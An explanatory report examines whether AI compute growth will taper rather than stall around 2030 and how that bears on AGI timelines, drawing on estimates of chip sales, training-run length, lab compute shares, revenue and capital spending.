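# Will AI compute growth taper rather than stall around 2030, and does it matter for AGI timelines?

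## What is the scaling-window argument, and what does the tapering objection dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Many forecasts of its arrival rely on compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. Compute has grown several-fold a year in the current era of AI. Many forecasters expect this growth to slow around 2030, as money, chip factories, power plants and trained researchers become harder to add.

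The scaling-window argument is that AGI will either arrive by about 2030, while compute is still growing very fast, or probably arrive much later. People who raise the tapering objection expect growth to slow over several years to a lower rate and stay there, rather than stop in 2030. They argue that the remaining growth could keep AGI about as likely in any one year of the 2030s as in any one year of the late 2020s.

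### Compute, effective compute and exponential growth

Analysts usually measure compute in operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications, but they also count it in chips. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. The compute stock is all the AI chips installed at a given time, which companies divide between training, experiments and serving customers.

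Training compute for leading AI models has grown more than fourfold a year, while the total compute available for training and running AI grows about threefold, according to Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, March 2025, updated October 2026). Training compute grew faster because companies gave training a rising share of their chips, which cannot exceed 100%.

Better algorithms get more performance from the same chips. By Todd's figures, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. Effective compute is compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. The idea goes back at least to a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who converted algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

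Growth in compute and growth in efficiency multiply. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute this year. If it uses 400 units next year and each unit accomplishes three times as much, the new model has the equivalent of 1,200 of this year's units. After another year at the same pace, the equivalent is 14,400 units.

Compute growth is still exponential if it slows to a smaller constant multiple per year, but each tenfold increase takes longer. If compute triples every year, it grows tenfold in about two years and one month. If it grows 1.5-fold every year, the same increase takes about five years and eight months. Tenfold increases, or orders of magnitude, are the natural unit here because, historically, each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a fairly steady gain in performance.

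### The argument, step by step

Todd's version runs as follows.

1. AI progress follows compute and research labour. More compute makes models better directly, and it also lets researchers run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a stricter version from a formal model. They find that growth in the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete as measured by how long human experts need for it, must be proportional to growth in compute.
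2. Both inputs are growing unusually fast. Total compute triples every year. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025, and the yearly number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years.
3. Both inputs meet limits around 2028–2032. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced chip-making capacity, so after one more doubling their number can grow only as fast as manufacturers build new factories. A hundredfold step beyond the training clusters now planned for 2028 would cost trillions of dollars. And if the research workforce has to double every one to three years, the supply of capable people eventually runs out.
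4. When the inputs slow, progress slows. Todd estimates that with compute growing at about 50% a year, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If the growth of the workforce drops sharply as well, it would take five to seven.
5. The yearly chance of AGI is therefore highest before the limits bind and lower afterwards, unless AI has by then become good enough to overcome them.

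The argument depends heavily on the exception in its last step. Todd describes a race in which AI revenue has to grow fast enough to pay for the next round of training, and AI has to start contributing to research before companies run out of people to hire. If both happen in time, progress continues or speeds up, and the limits of 2028–2032 matter much less.

The move from the fourth step to the fifth also relies on a premise, which Todd states as the claim that more powerful AI is most likely to appear when compute and labour are "growing most dramatically". The growth rate would matter if AGI required a definite amount of effective compute and nobody knew the amount. A year in which effective compute rises twelvefold covers more than a full order of magnitude of candidate amounts, while a year in which it doubles covers less than a third of one. On almost any forecast the compute stock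 will be far larger in 2035 than in 2027, but if AGI has not arrived by then, developers will already have tried nearly all the smaller amounts. The premise is weaker if AGI depends on an insight that takes years of work with plentiful compute, because the size of the stock and the passage of time then matter more.

Todd's article also uses two different thresholds. It defines AGI as AI that does almost all cognitive tasks *better* than humans, which is slightly more demanding than the usual definition. But its sentence about a falling yearly chance refers to "AI capable of contributing to AI research", which is a much lower threshold. On a loose reading, AI has already met it, since Todd reports OpenAI's statement that its strongest internal model can do the work of a human intern. The argument is stronger as a claim about AGI, or about AI that can do most of the research by itself.

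### Two kinds of yearly chance

The phrase "the yearly chance of AGI" can mean two things. The conditional annual probability is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The unconditional annual probability is the chance, judged from today, that AGI arrives in that year.

Suppose the conditional chance, meaning the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before, is 10% every year. Judged from today, the chance that AGI arrives in year 1 is 10%. There is a 90% chance that it doesn't, so the chance that it arrives in year 2 is 0.9 × 10% = 9%. By year 10 the chance has dropped to 3.9%, even though AI development hasn't slowed down. The table compares this steady case with a window case, in which the conditional chance falls to 4% after year 5. The numbers are invented for illustration.

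| Year | Steady case: conditional | Steady case: unconditional | Window case: conditional | Window case: unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 6.6% | 10% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 10% | 5.9% | 4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.9% | 4% | 2.0% |

The unconditional chance falls in both cases, so a forecast curve that slopes downward after 2030 is no evidence of a scaling window. The scaling-window argument is about the conditional chance, which drops from 10% to 4% in the window case. That drop lowers the chance of AGI at some point in the ten years only from about 65% in the steady case to 52% in the window case, because the early years contribute so much to both totals.

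The conditional chance can also fall for a reason unrelated to compute. In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson treated attempts to build AGI as a series of trials and revised the estimated chance of success after each failure. *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a guide to that report from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, writes the quantity as P(AGI next year | no AGI yet). Each calendar year is assumed to have the same unknown chance of success, so every year without AGI is a reason to lower the estimate. Under the simplest such rule, Laplace's rule of succession, the estimate after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2), which gives 10% after eight failed years and 5% after eighteen. Davidson found severe problems with applying that rule directly to AGI and replaced it with a more general family of rules, which also lower the estimate after each failure. If 2030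 passes without AGI, forecasters will therefore have some reason to lower their estimate for 2031 even if compute is still tripling. The tapering objection can remove only the part of the fall that comes from slower compute growth.

### Stall or taper

A stall is a fall in compute growth to near zero within a year or two, while a taper is a fall over several years to a lower but still positive rate. Predicting a taper leaves open how far growth will slow. If it slows from today's threefold a year to twofold, compute will grow about a thousandfold in ten years at the new rate. If it slows to 1.25-fold, compute will grow about ninefold over the same period.

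Thomas Kwa's forecasting model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), assumes that compute growth tapers but stays fairly high. (METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.) In the model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. The yearly multiple then falls linearly from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058, so compute is still growing about 1.7-fold a year in 2040. Kwa assumes that growth in research labour slows much more abruptly, from doubling every year until 2029 to 10% a year after that.

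Todd's figure for the 2030s is lower, but it isn't a stall either. With 20% more chips each year and a 30% annual gain in chip efficiency, compute would grow by a little over 50% a year (1.2 × 1.3). In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) projects that once spending stops rising, growth will fall from about 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold, the rate at which hardware gets cheaper.

Part of the dispute is about wording. The stark version of the argument, AGI by around 2030 or a significant slowdown, appears in 80,000 Hours' summary, but Todd introduces it as a simplification and later writes, "Progress won't suddenly halt — it'll slow more gradually." The article gives a 30% chance to a medium scenario, in which progress starts to slow and transformative AI still arrives before 2036. Todd already accepts that compute growth will taper, so the disagreement must be about how high the later growth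 rate is and how it affects the conditional chance of AGI.

### Three claims inside the objection

The objection contains three separate claims:

1. Compute growth will decline smoothly.
2. It will settle at a substantial rate.
3. That rate will keep the conditional annual probability of AGI from falling.

None of these follows from the one before it, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Whether the decline is smooth depends on how long projects take to build and how investors behave when returns are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how the decline could be gradual. Investors expand in stages and wait to see the returns, and each tenfold expansion adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. The path also depends on whether one tracks a company's total compute or only its training compute. A company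 whose total compute is growing more slowly could still increase its training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of its chips. In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov agreed that compute might average about 1.55-fold growth a year from 2028 to 2045, but expected a crash in the early 2030s, with "wailing and gnashing of teeth", before investment recovered from a lower base.

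The rate at which growth settles depends on factories, electricity, revenue and the price of computation. Growth can decline smoothly to 5% a year or to 100%. The word "substantial" is also unclear without a number. Growth of 50% a year would be extraordinary in most industries, but in orders of magnitude per year it is only a little over a third of the present pace.

The claim about probability is the hardest to establish. If the chance of AGI in a given year depends on how many orders of magnitude compute grows that year, then slower, steady growth still lowers the annual chance to a new steady level, as predicted. Something would have to make up for the slower growth to prevent that fall. AI might take over enough of the research to replace the missing compute and labour. The amount of compute that AGI requires might lie just beyond what companies reach by 2030, so that even slow growth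 soon gets there. A delay between compute and progress would also help for a while. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032. Even good evidence about chip factories and power plants cannot settle whether any of these offsets is large enough.

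## How fast is AI compute growing now, and which sources of growth run out?

Published estimates of AI compute growth range from about 2.5-fold to 5-fold a year, mostly because they measure different things. Nearly all come from one research group, Epoch AI, and share data and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

| Measure | Growth per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
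| Training compute of the largest language models | 5× | Little data on closed models since early 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Counts delivered chips, including idle ones |
| Computing power of the largest single data centre | 3.3× | Only ten data points so far |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | Prices change, so dollars are not operations |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | Same |

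The fivefold figure for training compute comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026. It covers the years since 2020 and has a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest run with a public estimate is still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the trend provides little information about 2026.

Chip sales are better documented. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth had been about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures sales in H100-equivalents, so a chip with 2.3 times the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic counts as 2.3 H100s.

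The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A large site makes a large training run easier, but its owner may use it for several jobs at once.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing faster than any other measure except training compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the company paid close to $10 billion for them in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The performance per dollar of AI chips has also risen 49% a year since 2023. But rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, so labs that rent don't get the whole gain.

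### Sales and stock

The stock of installed chips can grow at a different rate from sales. Suppose the industry sells 1 unit of compute in 2022, six times as much in 2023, and 2.5 times as much in each later year. The stock then grows 3.1-fold in 2024, 2.7-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2026. Its growth slows even though sales still grow 2.5-fold a year, because the 2023 jump made sales unusually large relative to the existing stock, and that effect fades gradually.

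Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that total AI compute capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It later estimated that capacity tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold over the most recent year. The 2023 surge is enough to explain the differences between these figures, so they don't by themselves show a taper.

By the same arithmetic, growth in installed compute would taper rather than stall if spending on chips suddenly stopped growing. If spending stayed level and each dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute every year, a stock now growing 2.5-fold a year would grow about 1.8-fold in the next year, 1.6-fold in the year after and 1.55-fold in the third. This gives some support to the claim that compute growth will decline smoothly, but only if spending stays level, because a crash in spending would slow growth more sharply.

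### Why training compute can outgrow the stock

The compute that goes into one training run is a product of five quantities:

training compute = world stock × the lab's share of it × the run's share of the lab's chips × length of the run × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Growth rates multiply in the same way, so training compute grows faster than the world stock whenever any of the other four factors is rising.

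None of those four can rise for long. The two shares and utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and run length has an economic limit. They are one-time sources of growth, meaning that each can raise training compute to a higher level but then adds nothing to the growth rate. Growth in the world stock also comes partly from a one-time source, because AI chips have been taking a growing share of the world's most advanced chip production. Faster chips and additional factories are lasting sources, with no fixed ceiling in sight, although their pace can change.

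### Longer training runs

Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that training runs for leading language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Their length is limited because a developer who wants a model by a certain date can train for longer only by starting earlier, with worse chips and algorithms.

Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, for a combined improvement of about 4.05-fold a year. If a training run lasts T years and has to end on a fixed date, its effective compute is then proportional to T × 4.05^(−T). This is largest when T is 1/ln(4.05), or 0.715 years (8.6 months), which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. In a longer run, the developer loses more from using older technology than it gains from the extra time.

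If the length of training runs keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, it will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Counting back from that date, a typical frontier run should now last about seven and a half months, so runs can get only 15% longer. Even if the true limit is 14.2 months, the top of Epoch AI's range, runs can't double in length.

It is hard to check whether the finding has held, because the central date is still five months off and the few public estimates of run length mostly predate 2026. Runs may already have stopped lengthening. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* sets the limit at a full year, which moves the date to about March 2029, but adds that competition to release products could keep runs shorter.

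Training runs could even start to get shorter. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the formula above would put the best run length at under six months, so developers would have reason to shorten their runs. In effective compute, the faster algorithmic progress would more than make up for the lost training time, but raw training compute would grow more slowly.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, based on its older estimate that runs lengthened 1.53-fold a year. With the newer estimate of 1.4-fold a year, and training compute growing fivefold a year, the share is closer to a fifth, measured in orders of magnitude.

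### A larger share of a lab's chips for training

Raising the share of compute that goes to final training runs is the source of growth with the most room left. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, which means running models for users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models. If that pattern held in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute, and their share could in principle rise more than fourfold. Anthropic put a slightly larger share into R&D in 2025, spending $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference by Epoch AI's figures.

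A rough calculation suggests even more slack. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they could have performed the 5 × 10^26 operations used to train Grok 4 in about four days. In nine months, they could perform about 3 × 10^28 operations, roughly 65 times as many. Undisclosed training runs since then have probably used up some of that slack.

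No lab would use all of it. Labs need inference to earn the money that pays for chips, and experiments to find the better algorithms that make a large run worthwhile. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas argued that labs need to get the algorithms right before they commit to a long and costly run. R&D's share of OpenAI's compute fell between 2024 and 2025. A lab could reverse this shift for a few years if its supply of chips tightened, but its algorithms would improve more slowly or it would earn less revenue.

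### A larger share of the world's chips for frontier labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The range is wide partly because nobody knows how quickly buyers install chips. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running. The labs' share was probably still under half with Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab included. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five labs, published in September 2026, add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of a stock of 16 million.

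The five labs together could grow at most about 2.6-fold by taking chips from everyone else. A single lab could grow more this way. OpenAI held only 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that one company could gather 10% to 40% for a training run.

The labs are quickly running out of room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, though. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world stock tripled in 2025, so its share was rising by about a third a year. In an Epoch AI scenario, the top two labs start with 20% of the stock and gain at that pace, which doubles their share in two and a half years and brings it to about 80% within five. If all five labs gained at the same pace from 38%, they would have every AI chip in the world by the spring of 2029. Their share will stop growing well before that,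 because social networks need chips to rank posts and advertisements, and other developers need them to run open-weight models.

Once the labs' share of total compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI estimates that to keep up fourfold growth after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

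### A larger AI share of advanced chip production

The evidence is thinnest on how much more chipmaking capacity AI can take from other products. Todd estimates that AI chips already use about half of advanced capacity, so their share could double only once more, and even that may be hard. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two, limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processor dies did not. Giving AI chips all the advanced factory capacity now used for phones and laptops would not relieve either shortage.

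### What remains when the one-time sources are gone

The table splits fivefold growth in training compute into its sources and then sets the one-time sources to 1.

| Source of growth | Multiple per year now | After one-time sources run out |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| More advanced chip factories | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| AI's rising share of advanced chip production | 1.5 | 1 |
| Frontier labs' rising share of AI chips | 1.33 | 1 |
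| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 1 |
| Everything else, including utilisation | 1.07 | 1 |
| Product | 5.0 | 1.7 |

The chip-speed figure is Epoch AI's estimate for the hardware in past training runs, and the 20% growth in factories is Todd's figure. The growth in AI's share of production is the remainder needed to reach the observed 2.5-fold growth in chip sales. The last row before the product is also a remainder. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 projection, splits growth in the world's stock of AI compute similarly, with 1.35-fold growth from better chips and 1.65-fold from producing more of them.

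Training compute grows 3.6-fold a year once training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI's direct estimate for runs of fixed length is a little lower, at 3.2-fold. Growth falls to 2.7-fold when the labs' share of the world's chips also stops rising, and without the small remainder it is 2.5-fold, the same as growth in chip sales. The largest drop, to 1.7-fold, comes when AI's share of advanced chip production can't rise any further. That share can double only once more, which would take about 20 months if it grows 1.5-fold a year.

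In orders of magnitude, 1.7-fold annual growth is about a third of the present pace. At that rate, a tenfold increase in training compute would take about four years and five months, compared with 17 months now.

The labs' contribution may be smaller than the table implies. Epoch AI found that the computing power used in frontier training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year, while the world's stock of Nvidia chips had grown 2.3-fold, so labs may have only recently begun to increase their share. That would affect how growth declines but not the 1.7-fold figure. The number of new factories matters much more. If advanced capacity grew 10% a year, training compute would grow 1.5-fold a year, and if capacity grew 40%, training compute would almost double.

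These estimates also have the one-time sources running out at different times between 2027 and 2029, so growth in training compute would slow in steps over several years. Labs could make the slowdown more gradual by shifting chips from experiments and inference to the final training run. If the final run's share of compute rose fourfold over five years, training compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold.

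### Do the data already show a taper?

Growth in chip sales has clearly slowed once, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold. But 2023 was an exceptional year, and the slowdown was over by 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. By contrast, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

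Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expects two larger sites to open and bring the size of the largest data centre back to trend. That size still looks likely to fall short of the trend, because Meta's Hyperion, the largest site planned, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, when the fitted trend reaches about 5 million. Growth since September 2024 would then average about threefold a year, slightly below the current 3.3-fold and well within the margin of error.

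OpenAI's plans show a mild slowdown as well. The electrical capacity of its data centres tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year.

This evidence is not enough to show that growth is tapering. Growth has been roughly steady since 2024, and the small declines in planned capacity could disappear if one or two projects expanded. If the estimates of remaining room for growth are right, growth in training compute should slow first, from about 2027, as training runs stop getting longer. Labs now publish less about training compute than about the other measures, so outsiders may not recognise the slowdown until some time after it begins.

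## Can AI revenue and economic growth keep investment rising?

Better AI models earn more revenue, which companies spend on more chips to train even better models. Investors speed up this loop by paying for chips before the revenue arrives.

Higher spending is the largest source of growth in compute. Of the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales, better chips account for a factor of about 1.4 and higher spending for a factor of 1.8. Companies could probably keep raising spending at this rate until about 2030 if AI revenue more than doubles every year. By then, AI spending would take up so much of the world's output that it could hardly grow faster than the economy.

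### How fast is revenue growing?

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of the revenue from frontier models. Their combined annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $30 billion at the start of 2026. By August 2026 it was $105 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

80,000 Hours estimates that frontier revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold in 2026 up to the end of September. The last figure appears to be an annual rate, because revenue had risen about 3.5-fold since January. You and Bye's data, which end in August, imply an annual rate of 7.5-fold, so moving the end date by a month or two changes the estimate a lot. Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud providers differently, with Anthropic booking the full price and OpenAI only its own cut.

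If revenue keeps tripling every year, it will grow from $100 billion to $10 trillion in a little over four years, around the end of 2030. At 5.5-fold a year, it would get there in mid-2029. Todd chose $10 trillion as a rough guess at what a system close to AGI would earn. That is just under a tenth of world output, while white-collar wages are about a quarter. The extrapolation shows what the trend would require, but it is weak evidence that the trend will last. As You and Bye point out, two more years of tripling after revenue reached $10 trillion would make it about as large as today's world economy.

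Growth may already be slowing. The two companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, compared with $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. But 47% a quarter is still 4.7-fold a year, the same as the two companies' combined growth in 2025.

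You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have caused a temporary spurt in revenue growth, as ChatGPT did earlier. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and threefold in 2024. If this pattern repeats, growth could fall to twofold a year, then to 50%, and eventually to the 20–30% of mature technology companies. Whether growth slows this way depends on how many more thresholds AI can cross, such as running large projects or doing office work outside coding.

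AI revenue has so far grown faster than forecasters expected. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolated threefold annual growth. In a 2025 podcast with Edelman, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that tripling would be very hard to maintain and that doubling every year until 2030 was more plausible. Revenue still has to grow about a hundredfold to reach $10 trillion.

### Can companies pay for the chips?

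Large technology companies pay for most AI data centres, and they can draw on much larger businesses than the AI labs can. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They spent about $410 billion in 2025, so the plans imply growth of about 1.8-fold in a year.

The table compares the two frontier labs' revenue with a slightly broader spending series from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

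| Year | Large technology companies' capital spending | OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Spending ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $241 billion | $6.5 billion (year end) | 37 |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $30 billion (year end) | 14 |
| 2026 | $777 billion (expected) | $105 billion (August) | 7 |

AI revenue is catching up with spending, which supports the view that investment can keep rising. The ratio between the two overstates the gap, because some of the spending goes to warehouses, ordinary cloud services and advertising systems, which earn their own revenue.

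But the companies are running out of spare cash. Epoch AI compared capital spending at five large technology companies (the four above and Oracle) with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Spending was growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, free cash flow, the difference between the two, would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026.

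Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $51.4 billion in that quarter, or 121% of its operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Meta's free cash flow also turned negative (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). The trends had put the shift to negative free cash flow in early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. One quarter's cash flow can be misleading, but both companies have needed outside money sooner than expected.

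Suppose the five companies spend $830 billion in 2026 and their cash flow just covers it. If both trends continue, in 2029 they would spend $4.1 trillion and generate $1.5 trillion in cash, so they would have to raise about $2.5 trillion from outside that year. Faster growth in cash flow could shrink the gap. Google's cloud revenue doubled over the past year to $31 billion a quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). If the companies stopped raising outside money, their spending could still grow with their cash flow, at 23% a year.

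Anthropic also came under strain, with an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit of $974 million in the second. The company mainly blamed compute bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year deals. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. However, its expenses included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

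Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $70 billion is roughly a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it can cover the first year even if growth stops. The remaining $825 billion equals about 12 years of revenue at the current rate, so Anthropic can pay it only if it keeps growing.

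Lenders have been willing to lend against that growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google-designed chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Most of the guaranteed debt carries 5.75% interest, while lenders charge 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Since lenders funded even the debt without a guarantee, though at a higher rate, Epoch AI reasonably concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

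The guarantees are less reassuring in a downturn, because Broadcom and Google, which back much of this debt, both earn money from AI chips. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might stop paying just as its guarantors' income dropped. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that investors' worries about AI spending already helped erase $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100 at the end of October.

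Financial analysts expect spending to level off after 2027. The consensus in Vanguard's chart is about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030. This forecast may be too low, since the four largest spenders raised their plans for 2026 by about $80 billion between January and July. But even if it is correct, level spending would cause compute growth to taper rather than stall.

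### How soon does spending hit the size of the economy?

The four companies plan to spend $740 billion in 2026, about 0.6% of world output, which is about $120 trillion a year. The table shows what happens if this spending keeps growing 1.8-fold a year, with world output held at $120 trillion for simplicity.

| Year | Spending | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.74 trillion | 0.6% |
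| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.1% |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 2.0% |
| 2029 | $4.3 trillion | 3.6% |
| 2030 | $7.8 trillion | 6.5% |

Spending reaches 5% of world output, or $6 trillion a year, in early 2030, after about three and a half years. The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything from housing to roads, so AI would then account for about a fifth of all investment.

The 5% ceiling is arbitrary, but doubling it to 10% would delay the date by only 14 months at this growth rate. Epoch AI expects total AI capital spending, a broader measure of investment, to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Starting from that figure would bring the date forward by about six months.

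Once AI spending stops rising as a share of output, it can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows 3% a year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute every year, companies can buy about 1.44 times as much compute each year as the year before. The installed stock would approach that growth rate over several years. A limit on AI's share of output would therefore make compute growth taper rather than stall, provided that computation keeps getting cheaper.

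### How much revenue would justify this?

Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they use it. If they use it for five years and spending grows 1.8-fold a year, most of the equipment is new, and the yearly charge is only about 43% of current spending. If spending then levels off, the charge keeps rising until it equals spending. Profits can therefore shrink after investment stops growing, which makes it harder for companies to keep spending at a high level.

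At the 5% ceiling, the yearly charge would be about $2.6 trillion. Revenue across the generative AI market was close to $200 billion a year in August 2026, according to an estimate from the newsletter Exponential View, reported by You and Bye. To cover the charge, that revenue would have to grow about 2.1-fold a year until early 2030. With the flat spending that analysts expect, the charge in 2030 would be about $1.1 trillion, and revenue would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year.

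These thresholds are rough. Leaving out salaries and profit makes them too low, but counting all of the companies' spending as AI spending makes them too high. Omitting the cost of running the data centres matters less, because a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Both thresholds are far below the present growth rate. Revenue growth could fall by more than half and still support 1.8-fold growth in spending until the ceiling. But if revenue growth dropped to 50% a year by 2028, companies would struggle to increase spending.

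### Could AI make the economy grow fast enough?

The ceiling would rise faster if AI sped up the economy. Normally, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because the number of workers grows slowly. Economists often write this as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and α is about one third. If capital doubles and labour stays the same, output rises only 26%.

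If AI and robots could do every job, the economy could produce its own labour. Doubling both capital and AI labour would then double output, and some of that output would pay for the next doubling. Before wear and tear, the growth rate would be the share of output reinvested divided by the value of capital measured in years of output. If society reinvests 60% and the capital, including the AI workers, is worth two years of output, the economy grows 30% a year. If society reinvests a quarter and the capital is worth three years of output, which is closer to today's economy, it grows 8% a year, and wear and tear takes away more than half of that. Explosive growth therefore requires full automation, cheap AI workers and a lot of reinvestment. Better technology, some of it found by AI, could add to the growth.

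GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, connects this process to investment in compute. In outline, it has four parts:

1. Effective compute = chips × hardware improvement × software improvement.
2. The share of tasks that AI can do rises from 0 to 1 as effective compute grows.
3. Output depends on capital, human labour and AI labour, with AI working on the automated tasks.
4. Output = consumption + investment in capital, chips and research.

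The model then finds the investment path that gives people the most benefit from consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. With its standard settings, the best choice is to invest about $25 trillion in AI almost immediately. That is about a fifth of world output and 60 times what the large technology companies spent in 2025. In the model, if full automation is possible and would multiply output, it is worth giving up a lot of consumption to get it sooner.

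Yafah Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data, rejects this part of the model. In the podcast with Sevilla, Edelman said GATE assumes people will invest based on the probability of a huge future payoff. Real investors don't know whether to put billions or trillions into AI, so they look at current revenue and spend some multiple of it, perhaps ten. The actual multiple has fallen from 37 to 7 in two years, so ten is only a rough guide, but it comes much closer to actual spending than GATE does. GATE is better read as an estimate of how much investment full automation would justify than as a forecast of what investors will do.

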